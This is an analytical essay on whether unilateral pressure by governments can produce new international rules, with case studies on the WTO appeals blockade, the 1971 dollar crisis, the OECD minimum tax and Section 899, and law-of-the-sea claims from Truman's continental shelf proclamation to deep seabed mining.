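The 1994 negotiators ended the losing country's veto over rulings but kept the consensus requirement for appointments to the Appellate Body. The United States used that requirement to block new appointments as members' terms expired. By December 2019, the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear an appeal.

This also let losing governments block rulings again. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending as long as the appellate body has no judges. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". In September 2026 a WTO legal official counted 25 such appeals, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The system still settles some disputes, because many losing governments have chosen not to appeal. Members had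 filed 55 new cases by October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

Washington's main complaint is that the Appellate Body exceeded its mandate by creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. In October 2026, the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It rejects the argument that the body should resume work while members discuss reform. On 24 November, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO begin filling the body's vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

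The blockade also hurts the United States, because countries that lose to it can block the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. The United States has filed 124 complaints at the WTO, more than any other member. But it has also gained from the deadlock. In December 2022, panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. It blocked the rulings by appealing them, and declared that no panel could review measures it had taken for national security.

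### What the others did instead

In June 2022 ministers set a deadline of 2024 for restoring the dispute system. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records how they missed it. A Guatemalan diplomat, Marco Molina, began coordinating talks in February 2023. The United States circulated a paper that July with no proposals in it. Molina produced a draft text in February 2024 and reportedly lost his post a week later, which ended his talks. A second coordinator, Usha Dwarka-Canabady, took over in May. That December the chair of the WTO's General Council reported some progress in her talks, but members still had no agreement. The only reported convergence is on making the system easier for developing countries to use, and members still differ even on that.

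In 2020 other WTO members, including the European Union, China and Brazil, set up a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree in advance to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. It did not need American consent because it relies on an existing WTO article that lets governments settle disputes by arbitration. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement had 62 WTO members and covered 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The MPIA is a fairly successful bypass, but it cannot bind the United States or anyone else outside it.

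The EU and Brazil also changed their laws so that they could retaliate when a country loses before a panel and then appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Vidigal, in *The Unilateralization of Trade Governance*, sees in these laws the same argument that Sykes made for Section 301. On a narrow reading, Article 23 prohibits such retaliation. Vidigal thinks a government may still be entitled to retaliate under general international law, because the other side has blocked the dispute process that Article 23 requires governments to use. The threat of retaliation also gives losing countries a reason to accept arbitration.

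### Tariffs, and failure at Yaoundé

In April 2025 President Donald Trump announced a tariff of 10 percent on most imports, with higher rates for dozens of trading partners, without authorisation from a WTO ruling. His administration then bargained over the rates with individual partners, including the EU and Japan, but did not make removing the tariffs conditional on WTO reform. It also returned to Section 301. By November 2026 Brazil faced an extra duty of 25 percent after one investigation and 12.5 percent after another, which concerned forced labour. Brazil asked for a WTO panel and the United States objected. Under the 1994 rules an objection only delays a panel until the next request, but Washington could still block an unfavourable report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which was no longer functioning.

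Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 with the modest aims of agreeing on a plan for further reform talks and renewing a moratorium on customs duties for digital products such as e-books and software. Members had renewed it since 1998, and the United States wanted to make it permanent. Africanews' *WTO chief praises 'hard work' despite lack of deal at Yaounde talks* (2026) reports that many developing countries feared losing tax revenue, but India and the United States eventually agreed on a five-year extension.

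Brazil then blocked the text in protest at the lack of progress on agriculture. It had offered a two-year extension and later proposed four years with a review halfway, but the later proposal failed to win support. A diplomat told Reuters that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had spoken of "consequences" if the United States did not get a long extension (*WTO suffers fresh blow as reform push hits a wall*, The Straits Times). The threat didn't work, and the moratorium lapsed. The chance of a reform plan was lost too, because progress on reform depended on settling the moratorium, according to Africanews' *WTO talks in Yaounde end in deadlock over e-commerce customs duties* (2026). Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, thought Brazil had overestimated its leverage. He said the Americans would have accepted a loss in the past because they felt responsible for the system.

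As with appeals, some members went ahead without the rest, and by May, 60 of the 166 had joined a separate agreement that permanently bans duties on digital trade. The United States criticised the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for accepting the deposit of this agreement, while the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

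Reform talks resumed in Geneva on four subjects, including decision-making and fair competition. The WTO's General Council met in October but took no decisions on reform (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Later that month members still disagreed about whether to reopen existing rules, though the WTO (2026) described their discussions as increasingly substantive. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) called the talks "rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement". Separate meetings on disputes have considered making panel reports final, which would stop members from appealing to an Appellate Body that no longer functions, but in late November these were still information sessions.

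### Why the pressure worked only once

In the Uruguay Round the United States had a specific demand, and other governments knew what they would get by meeting it. If they accepted a court for trade disputes, Washington would stop judging violations on its own. Since 2019 the United States has explained in detail what it dislikes about the Appellate Body but has not offered a text that would lead it to lift its veto. Other governments cannot easily make a concession when they don't know which one would be enough.

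They also have less reason to believe that a concession would protect them. A member that agreed to a weaker Appellate Body could still face American tariffs, which Washington might justify on security grounds and refuse to let anyone review. Meanwhile, the MPIA has made it easier to refuse by restoring appeals between many of the largest traders.

American interests have changed too. In the 1980s the United States was often the frustrated complainant and stood to benefit from a stronger court. Today the absence of a final ruling lets it keep tariffs that a panel has found illegal. If the United States prefers this to any court the others would accept, the blockade is no longer a means of obtaining reform and may be the result it wants. Its stated complaints about the Appellate Body could still be sincere.

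Vidigal's classification of unilateral trade measures helps separate these aims. Constructive measures enforce existing rules when no court can do so. Reconstructive measures use access to a large market to set new standards for everyone, as the EU's deforestation rules do. Deconstructive measures replace common rules with whatever a government considers in its interest at the time. Section 301 was constructive when the United States used it to enforce GATT promises, but less clearly so when used to punish conduct that the GATT allowed. Vidigal classes the American tariffs on China from 2018 as deconstructive, along with Washington's refusal to accept any review of security measures. The 2025 tariffs probably belong there too, because they set different rates for different countries and were not based on any ruling.

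The labels describe a measure's purpose, and a constructive purpose does not guarantee reform. Purpose still matters, because a government can trade its threats for enforceable rules but has little to gain from doing so if it wants to remain free of them. A bargain like that of 1994 would therefore require the United States to want binding rulings again and to accept limits on its own tariffs that other governments believed it would keep.

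## Can breaking a monetary or tax bargain produce a new one?

The governments that met at Bretton Woods in 1944 wanted exchange rates that traders could rely on. Each member of the new International Monetary Fund (IMF) declared a parity for its currency and kept the market rate within 1 percent of it, usually by buying and selling dollars. The United States promised to sell gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce. A member could change its parity to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the IMF's founding articles did not define. Most governments put off doing so because a devaluation looked like failure and a revaluation angered exporters.

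By 1971 the American gold stock had shrunk to about $10 billion, and foreign governments held well over twice that in dollars, so the United States could keep its promise to exchange those dollars for gold only if most of them didn't ask. American officials thought the dollar was overvalued but could not easily correct it alone. If Washington raised the official gold price by 10 percent, other governments could change their own gold parities to match, leaving every exchange rate where it was. Washington needed West Germany and Japan to raise the value of their currencies, but the rules did not oblige countries with trade surpluses to do so. France wanted the United States to devalue against gold. Washington refused, partly because this would penalise governments that had kept dollars and reward those that had taken gold. Amending the IMF's articles required three fifths of the members and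 four fifths of the votes, and the United States could block any amendment because it held more than a fifth of the votes.

### The bargain of December 1971

Nixon's announcement of 15 August 1971 made the existing parities more expensive for other governments to defend, because any central bank that kept buying dollars would accumulate a currency it could no longer exchange for gold. Nixon also imposed a 10 percent import surcharge, which hurt foreign exporters and which he used as a bargaining chip for new exchange rates. The surcharge had a weak legal basis, because GATT let a country with balance-of-payments difficulties impose import quotas but not surcharges.

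European governments closed their currency markets for a week, and most of them let their currencies float when the markets reopened. Japan bought billions of dollars to try to hold the yen at 360 to the dollar, but gave up on 28 August. The US Treasury Secretary, John Connally, demanded a $13 billion improvement in the American balance of payments. The Europeans wanted the United States to contribute by devaluing the dollar against gold. In mid-December Nixon met President Georges Pompidou of France in the Azores and agreed to devalue.

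On 18 December ten governments settled the details at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. The official gold price rose to $38 an ounce, which raised sterling and the French franc 8.6 percent against the dollar. The yen rose 16.9 percent, to 308 per dollar, and the mark rose 13.6 percent. Currencies could now move 2.25 percent either side of their new rates. The United States lifted the surcharge two days later but did not resume selling gold.

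The move had therefore forced a realignment. Other governments accepted new parities and got the surcharge removed, as we would expect if the move worked by making failure to agree worse for them. But the surcharge was not the only cause. The mark and the yen had been floating for months and had already risen much of the way to their new rates, so the negotiators were partly ratifying changes the market had made. Washington also had to make the concession on gold that it had previously refused.

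### The reform that nobody completed

The Smithsonian parities were not backed by gold, and no government was willing to run its economy to maintain them. Britain floated the pound in June 1972. In February 1973 the United States devalued the dollar again, to $42.22 an ounce of gold, and Japan let the yen float. Another wave of dollar selling followed, and in March several European countries agreed to keep their currencies close to one another while letting them float against the dollar.

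Meanwhile, the IMF had set up the Committee of Twenty in 1972 to design a permanent replacement. The committee wanted parities that were "stable but adjustable", and a reserve asset issued by the IMF in place of gold and dollars. The United States proposed that a large rise in a country's reserves should trigger pressure on it to revalue, which would have given surplus countries obligations that Bretton Woods had not imposed on them. The Europeans cared more about making the United States settle its deficits in something other than dollars. The two sides never agreed, and after oil prices quadrupled in late 1973, governments could no longer predict their payments well enough to choose parities. In June 1974 the committee published an outline of a future system and recommended some interim steps.

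Fearon's waiting game helps explain why the realignment took four months while the designed system never came about. In late 1971 delay hurt governments because the surcharge was in force and they still regarded floating as an emergency. After March 1973 they found that they could manage with floating rates, so having no agreement did less harm and they were under less pressure to make concessions. The oil shock is a rival explanation, but the committee was divided before it.

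France still wanted fixed rates, while the United States wanted floating to be lawful. They reached a compromise at the Rambouillet summit in November 1975, and IMF members approved its substance in Jamaica two months later. The amended IMF articles took effect on 1 April 1978. A member may now choose any exchange-rate arrangement except a peg to gold, but it must not manipulate its rate to gain an unfair advantage, and the IMF monitors its policies. A return to general parities would need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block one. The reform binds every member, but it mainly legalised what the largest members were already doing.

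### A minimum tax that reached those who stayed out

The bargain that the United States broke in 2025 was only a few years old. Governments had long competed for multinational companies by cutting taxes on their profits, and companies shifted profits on paper to wherever the rate was lowest. In July 2021, 130 countries backed a minimum rate of at least 15 percent. Biden (2021), in *Statement by President Joe Biden on Today's Agreement of 130 Countries*, welcomed it as a way to halt the "race to the bottom". By October, more than 135 jurisdictions had joined the plan. They negotiated in the Inclusive Framework, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

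The minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, covers groups with revenue above €750 million. Suppose a subsidiary earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. Leaving aside an allowance for payroll and tangible assets, the group owes another $10 million to reach the 15 percent minimum. The subsidiary's country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

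That last rule made it hard for a country to protect its companies by staying out. If an American company paid only 10 percent on its profits at home, foreign governments could eventually collect the other 5 percent needed to reach the 15 percent minimum. Pillar Two thus changed what holdouts faced if they didn't agree, without requiring anyone to sign a treaty. According to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), no jurisdiction has to adopt the rules, but all members accept that others may apply them. The binding law is national or, in the European Union, a directive adopted in 2022.

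### The American threat

Congress had not brought American law into line with Pillar Two. In January 2025 President Trump declared by executive order that the agreement did not apply in the United States, and threatened to retaliate against countries that taxed American companies under it. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a tax bill containing a new Section 899, which the press called the "revenge tax". The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes in H.R. 1* (2025) identifies the undertaxed profits rule and some countries' taxes on digital services as the two main foreign taxes that American politicians had called unfair.

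Section 899 would have raised US taxes on people, companies and sovereign wealth funds from the offending countries, by up to 20 percentage points in the House version. It could also have hurt the United States. Industry groups told Senate leaders that it would create uncertainty and damage investor confidence, according to TRT World's *What is Section 899, Trump's 'revenge tax' that nearly reshaped global investment*. Insurance Journal's *G7 Agrees to Avoid Higher Taxes for US and UK Companies* (2025) reported that British businesses also worried about large extra tax bills.

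The Group of Seven large economies (G7) conceded before the bill became law. The G7 (2025) accepted a "side-by-side" system in a statement of 28 June that would exclude American-owned groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on their domestic and foreign profits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had asked Congress the day before to drop Section 899, and the law of 4 July did not contain it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes* (2026) records. The G7 offered only a "constructive dialogue" on taxing the digital economy, so the dispute over digital services taxes remained unresolved.

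The governments that conceded put the exchange in writing, which is unusually direct evidence that pressure worked. They called the removal of Section 899 "crucial to this overall understanding". They also gave other reasons in the same statement, including the minimum taxes that American companies already paid under US law and the successful spread of domestic top-up taxes. Members had already begun to accommodate the United States in July 2023, when they agreed a temporary relief that exempted a group's profits in its home country from the undertaxed profits rule, for financial years starting up to the end of 2025. The threat probably made this relief permanent and extended it to foreign profits. Trump's tariffs of April 2025 may have contributed too, since the same governments were bargaining over those.

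### The terms of the side-by-side package

The 147 members of the Inclusive Framework approved the package on 5 January 2026. A group can claim the exemption if its parent is in a country whose own laws effectively ensure a minimum level of tax on both domestic and foreign profits. In principle any country can ask to qualify, and the members will consider new requests made in 2027 or 2028. So far only the United States has qualified, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Side-by-Side Safe Harbour*.

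The American system is not equivalent to Pillar Two because it pools a company's foreign profits, whereas Pillar Two assesses each country separately. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent and the same amount in a country that taxes it at 25 percent. Under Pillar Two, it would owe a $10 million top-up for the first country. Under American law, its average foreign tax rate would be 15 percent, roughly enough for it to owe nothing more.

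Exempt groups still have to pay domestic top-up taxes wherever they operate. The package also gives companies from every country a simpler way to calculate their tax rate and treats some tax incentives tied to real activity more generously. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* quotes Zorka Milin of the Financial Accountability and Corporate Transparency (FACT) Coalition as saying that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax.

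How much it preserves depends on the domestic taxes. In the earlier example, a country taxes a subsidiary at 5 percent. If the parent is German, another government will collect the missing $10 million if the country doesn't, so it may as well collect the money itself. If the parent is American, no other government will now collect it under Pillar Two, and the low-tax country could attract American companies by not collecting it either. It can't do this only for American companies, because a domestic top-up tax must treat exempt and non-exempt groups alike. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) explains that in September 2026 the Inclusive Framework also ruled out taxes that apply only to groups facing a top-up elsewhere. Other governments will generally disregard such a tax when they calculate what a company owes.

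Some low-tax jurisdictions seem content to collect the minimum tax. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect substantial windfalls. He asks whether this means that the tax is working or that governments will start a new round of competition, using incentives to attract companies. It is too early to tell from the revenue, because these jurisdictions could still change their laws once they see how American companies respond.

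The exemption applies to profits from 2026 onwards, but only where national law provides for it. More than 60 countries had implemented the minimum tax by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), and many now have to amend their laws. Amending the EU directive would have needed every member state's consent, so the European Commission instead published a notice on 12 January that applied the package through an existing article of the directive. *The GloBE Side-by-Side System and Its Legal Implementation in the EU*, a 2026 article in a tax law journal, argues that this may take the delegation of lawmaking power to outsiders too far. Luxembourg's government filed a bill in July. Ireland's was still before parliament in late November and was expected to pass by the end of the year, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026).

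### Reform or exemption?

Both American moves quickly produced a political deal, but the legal one took longer. Nixon had new parities in four months, but the IMF's amended articles took more than six and a half years. The G7 conceded 37 days after the House passed Section 899, and the wider forum followed about six months later. The tax deal was easier to implement because it needed only agreed guidance and changes to national laws, while Nixon's demands eventually required a treaty amendment.

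The United States imposed its import surcharge in 1971, and importers and foreign exporters bore the cost for four months. Governments that had held dollars instead of converting them to gold also lost. A central bank with $1 billion had a claim on 28.6 million ounces of gold at $35 an ounce but only 26.3 million at $38, and the United States would no longer exchange its dollars for gold at either price. Section 899 never took effect, so its cost to the United States was mostly a few weeks of uncertainty for investors. The lasting cost of the exemption falls on governments that give up revenue and on the foreign competitors of American companies. A European group can still owe a top-up tax on low-taxed profits in the United States, while an American group with the same profits owes none.

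The American government got much closer to what it wanted in 2025 than in 1971, but the result was less of a reform. The IMF amendment gave every member the same freedom to float its currency. The side-by-side package changed some rules for everyone, but its central provision exempts companies from the United States, the country that made the threat. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* also describes the deal as an exemption. Other countries were already putting the minimum tax into law, so the regime wasn't stalled, and they agreed to exempt the United States largely to save the rest of it.

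The Inclusive Framework has promised to review the arrangement by 2029. It will look for companies that move their headquarters to qualify for the exemption, and for profits shifted to places with low taxes and no domestic top-up tax. Members have committed to act on any substantial risk they find, but have not said how. They decide by consensus, so the United States could presumably block a remedy it disliked, and Congress could bring back Section 899.

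## Can a state change the law of the sea by acting first?

The American demands over exchange rates and the minimum tax could succeed only through an agreement with other governments. A state can sometimes change the law of the sea without other states signing anything, because much of that law grew out of custom.

Customary international law consists of rules that bind states even if they have signed no treaty. Scharf (2014), in *Accelerated Formation Of Customary International Law*, gives the two traditional tests for such a rule. States must widely follow the practice, and they must do so in the belief that the law requires it. A new claim fails both tests on the day a government makes it, and may well be illegal. Whether it becomes law then depends on how other governments respond. If they make similar claims, the practice spreads. If they know of the claim and say nothing, courts may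 treat their silence as acceptance. If they protest, they help to preserve the old rule.

Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, a claim that spreads may come to bind a state that never responded to it. Most lawyers accept an exception for a state that objects while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. Some states' reactions also count for more than others'. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, looks for the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected". That phrase can favour countries with large fleets, but Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, argues that countries of the Global South can use it to gain more say over customary law.

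### A claim that every coastal state could copy

Until 1945 a coastal state controlled a narrow strip of water, and everything beyond was high seas, open to all. On 28 September that year, President Harry S. Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes out from the coast, as "appertaining to the United States". He argued that the world needed more oil, that companies would soon be able to extract it from the shelf, and that many deposits there extended out from land. He claimed only the seabed and what lay under it, so the waters above would remain high seas. The United States would settle boundaries with its neighbours by agreement, on "equitable principles".

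The claim caused the United States few problems at first, because no foreign company was drilling there. It did not break a deadlock, because nobody had tried to negotiate a general rule for the shelf, although a League of Nations conference had failed in 1930 to agree on the width of the coastal strip. The idea was not wholly new, since Britain and Venezuela had divided the seabed of the Gulf of Paria between them in 1942.

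Dunlap (2021) says in *Truman proclamations* that the proclamation set off a chain reaction of claims. Mexico claimed its own shelf within weeks. In 1946 Argentina claimed both its shelf and the water above it, and in 1947 Chile and Peru claimed 200 nautical miles of sea, including the fish. The United States protested that these claims went far beyond its own. Tran (2021) lists worse relations with Latin America among the proclamation's effects. Ecuador and Peru later arrested American tuna boats.

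The narrower claim to the seabed spread quickly, as other states copied it or did not object. In 1950 the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht called it virtually "instant custom", according to Scharf (2013) in *The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf*. In 1951, however, Lord Asquith, arbitrating an oil dispute in Abu Dhabi, held that the doctrine was not yet an established rule. But the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts such rules, had already produced articles on the shelf. The American Branch of the International Law Association (1952) found that the articles accorded with Truman's thesis, though they dropped the geological definition of the shelf and set no outer limit.

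In 1958 a UN conference in Geneva adopted a convention on the continental shelf. It gave each coastal state exclusive rights to the shelf's resources, out to a depth of 200 metres or beyond that as far as they could be exploited, and left the waters above as high seas. The International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969) then separated the convention's customary rules from the rest. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to apply its boundary rule, a line equally distant from each coast, to West Germany, which had not ratified the convention. The court refused, noting that the International Law Commission had proposed the rule with considerable hesitation and that the convention let states opt out of it. The convention allowed no opt-outs from its first three articles, which covered the coastal state's rights and the status of the waters above. In the court's view,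 the drafters had regarded those articles as reflecting existing or emerging custom.

Scharf attributes the speed of the change to postwar economic needs and new technology. Once companies could drill offshore, some government would probably have claimed the shelf soon. The United States claimed it early and influenced the form of the rule, since the convention kept Truman's distinction between the seabed and the water. Truman also succeeded largely because almost every coastal state could gain by copying him. But Washington couldn't stop others from using the precedent for larger claims. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal state an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles, with rights over the fish as well as the minerals. President Ronald Reagan proclaimed one for the United States the next year.

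### Canada's Arctic pollution law

In 1969 the American tanker *Manhattan* tested the Northwest Passage, the route through Canada's Arctic islands, as a way to ship oil from Alaska. Oil spilled among ice is very hard to clean up, and Canada could regulate foreign ships only close to its coast. Canada pressed for wider powers to prevent pollution at a conference in Brussels that November, but the resulting treaty let coastal states intervene on the high seas only after an accident had created a grave danger. Canada thus faced something closer to a stalled regime than Truman had.

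Canada's parliament passed the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act in June 1970. Within 100 nautical miles of the Arctic coast, the government could set standards for ships' hulls, crews and equipment, turn away ships that failed to meet them, and hold polluters liable without proving fault. Canada did not claim to own these waters, which made the law easier for other states to tolerate.

In April, before the bill passed, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government also changed the terms on which Canada accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, so that no state could sue over the new law. The government argued that the existing law on pollution was too undeveloped for a court to apply. Critics could reasonably read the change as an admission that Canada expected to lose. But it also protected Canada's claim while other governments decided how to respond, since a judgment against Canada could have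 ended the claim before any other state copied it.

The United States protested that international law gave Canada no basis for such a zone. It feared that other coastal states would use the precedent to restrict shipping for other purposes, in waters that mattered to the US navy and US trade. It asked Canada to let the ICJ decide, and Canada declined. The dispute eased partly because the oil companies built a pipeline across Alaska instead, so Canada never had to enforce the law against regular American tanker traffic.

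Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union, which also had a long icy coast, largely settled the matter among themselves during negotiations on the 1982 convention. Their text became Article 234, which lets a coastal state make and enforce its own rules against pollution from ships in the parts of its 200-mile zone where ice covers the sea for most of the year and makes navigation exceptionally dangerous. The rules may not discriminate between countries and must take account of navigation. Elsewhere in the zone, a coastal state can normally hold foreign ships only to internationally accepted pollution standards.

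Both governments could accept this because Canada obtained a legal basis for its law over a zone twice as wide, and the United States confined the precedent to icy waters, where few countries could use it. By the mid-1970s many states were claiming 200-mile zones, so coastal states would probably have gained some control over pollution anyway. But Canada's law, not that trend, explains why they got special powers over ice-covered waters. The two governments still disagree about the Northwest Passage, which the United States regards as an international strait and Canada as internal waters.

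### The arrest of the *Estai*

Canada repeated this approach over fishing, but more aggressively. Some fish stocks straddle the edge of its 200-mile zone off Newfoundland, so foreign boats just outside could catch fish that Canada was trying to conserve. Canada had closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed. A regional body, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, set quotas for the high seas, but a member could exempt itself from its quota by filing an objection. For 1995, the organisation set a total Greenland halibut catch of 27,000 tonnes and allotted the European Union about an eighth of it. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes, more than two thirds of the total.

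Canada had prepared for a confrontation in May 1994 by giving its officers power to arrest certain foreign boats beyond the 200-mile limit and again excluding disputes over such arrests from the ICJ's jurisdiction. On 9 March 1995, Canadian officers chased the Spanish trawler *Estai*, fired warning shots and took it to St John's. European officials called this piracy, and Spain sent patrol ships and required visas for Canadians. Canada released the trawler within a week in return for a bond.

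The arrest quickly led to a regional bargain. On 20 April Canada and the EU agreed to put an observer on every boat and to tighten inspections. In return, Canada gave up some of its halibut so that the EU got a larger share than the organisation had allotted it. Canada also stopped applying its arrest law, whose authority nobody else recognised, to Spanish and Portuguese boats.

On 4 August a UN conference adopted a worldwide agreement on fish stocks that straddle national zones or migrate over long distances. The order of events makes it very unlikely that the arrest of the *Estai* caused the agreement. The 1992 Earth Summit had called for the conference, which began work in 1993. Its chairman, Satya Nandan of Fiji, had circulated a draft of a binding agreement in August 1994, seven months before the arrest, and delegates were revising that text when they met again on 27 March 1995. The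 arrest may have made them more willing to settle their remaining differences over enforcement, because it showed what a frustrated coastal state might do without a treaty.

The agreement doesn't endorse Canada's arrest of the *Estai* on its own authority. It lets inspectors from one party board another party's fishing boat on the high seas in an area covered by a regional organisation. If they find a serious violation, they must notify the country where the boat is registered, and may take the boat to port only if that country fails to respond or act. The EU, whose fleet the arrest targeted, did not ratify the agreement until December 2003, so any change in Europe's position took years to have legal effect. Spain sued Canada, but in 1998 the ICJ held that it had no jurisdiction because of Canada's exclusion, so no court has ruled on whether the arrest was lawful.

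### A treaty rewritten for an absent member

The deep seabed lies beyond every country's continental shelf. Parts of it are scattered with polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the UN General Assembly, with American support, declared this seabed the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries wanted an international authority to control mining and share the proceeds, while industrial countries mainly wanted secure licences for their companies.

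While the talks dragged on, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026) describes it as an interim measure to let American companies proceed until an international regime was in place. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union soon passed laws of their own, and several of these governments agreed not to license overlapping areas, which gave them the beginnings of a licensing system outside the talks.

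In April 1982, 130 states voted for the convention and four, including the United States, voted against. Reagan announced in July that he would not sign it because of its mining chapter, Part XI. In March 1983 he said the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea, which it regarded as customary law. The United States therefore lost much less by refusing to sign. Many governments had accepted the convention as a package, conceding on one subject to gain on another, while the United States now claimed most of the benefits and left out the part it disliked.

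The American refusal could not give the country's companies an internationally recognised right to mine. In 1984 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, issued four exploration licences to consortia that included Belgian, British, Canadian, German, Italian and Japanese companies. None of the consortia mined commercially, and two licences had lapsed by the end of the 1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service, NOAA acknowledged in 2017 that rights a company held under American law "are not secured internationally".

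In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal talks on the mining chapter, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that prevails over the chapter wherever the two conflict. Its changes corresponded closely to the American complaints.

| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners could be required to sell it to the Enterprise, the regime's own mining company | No compulsory transfer |
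| Production | Ceilings to protect mines on land | No ceilings |
| The Enterprise | Member states had to help finance its first mine | No such duty, and it must begin with joint ventures |
| Votes | Industrial countries had no secure way to block decisions | Small groups of states with major interests can block them, and the largest economy has a reserved seat |
| Later changes | Three quarters of members could eventually impose new mining rules on the rest | That procedure no longer applies |

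Guyana supplied the sixtieth and last ratification the convention needed in November 1993, eight months before this agreement. The convention would therefore take effect in November 1994 whatever happened to the mining chapter. The Congressional Research Service is mistaken when it writes that the convention received enough support to enter into force only after the agreement. Almost all the states that had ratified by November 1993 were developing countries. They were about to acquire an authority for seabed mining without most of the countries that had the money and technology to mine, which gave them a deadline and a good reason to compromise. The pressure came from a group of holdouts, since Britain and West Germany had also refused to sign, and France and Japan had signed but not ratified.

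Two other changes made the compromise easier. Metal prices had fallen since the 1970s, so commercial mining looked decades away, and developing countries were giving up revenue they no longer expected soon. The end of the Cold War had also discredited the central planning that inspired much of Part XI. The timing supports these explanations, since the American refusal had lasted eight years before serious talks began. But low prices don't explain why governments rewrote Part XI along the lines of Reagan's objections instead of leaving it unused. A general turn towards free markets could have led to some of the same changes, but hardly to a reserved seat for the largest economy. So the holdouts probably determined much of the compromise's content, while prices and the end of the Cold War explain why the others conceded when they did.

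The main industrial countries then joined, but the United States did not, even though the others had changed the treaty largely to satisfy it. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the full Senate has never voted on either.

### Nauru's deadline

The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which the convention created to regulate deep-sea mining, has issued contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining, because its members have not finished the necessary rules, known as the mining code. Under the 1994 agreement, a member whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the ISA to complete the rules within two years. If the rules are unfinished by then and a company applies, the ISA's Council must still consider the application and may approve it provisionally.

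Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, used this provision in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. It was exercising a treaty right and gave up little by doing so, but it acted without the other members' consent and threatened them with mining before they had agreed on any rules.

The deadline passed in July 2023 with the code unfinished. Nobody had applied for a contract, so the Council did not have to decide on one. It adopted a target of 2025 and missed that too. Nauru had assumed that members would prefer mining with rules to mining without them, but the prospect of mining also mobilised opponents. Palau and Fiji launched an alliance for a moratorium in 2022, and by August 2026 more than 45 countries wanted one, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

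### The American order of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 act. Within days The Metals Company, whose subsidiary stood to benefit from Nauru's deadline, applied to the United States instead. In January 2026 NOAA began accepting combined applications for exploration and commercial mining, and The Metals Company filed one the next day. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the company had raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. The larger area is roughly 1.5 percent of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico. Parts of it overlap with ISA exploration contracts that the company's subsidiaries hold through Nauru and Tonga.

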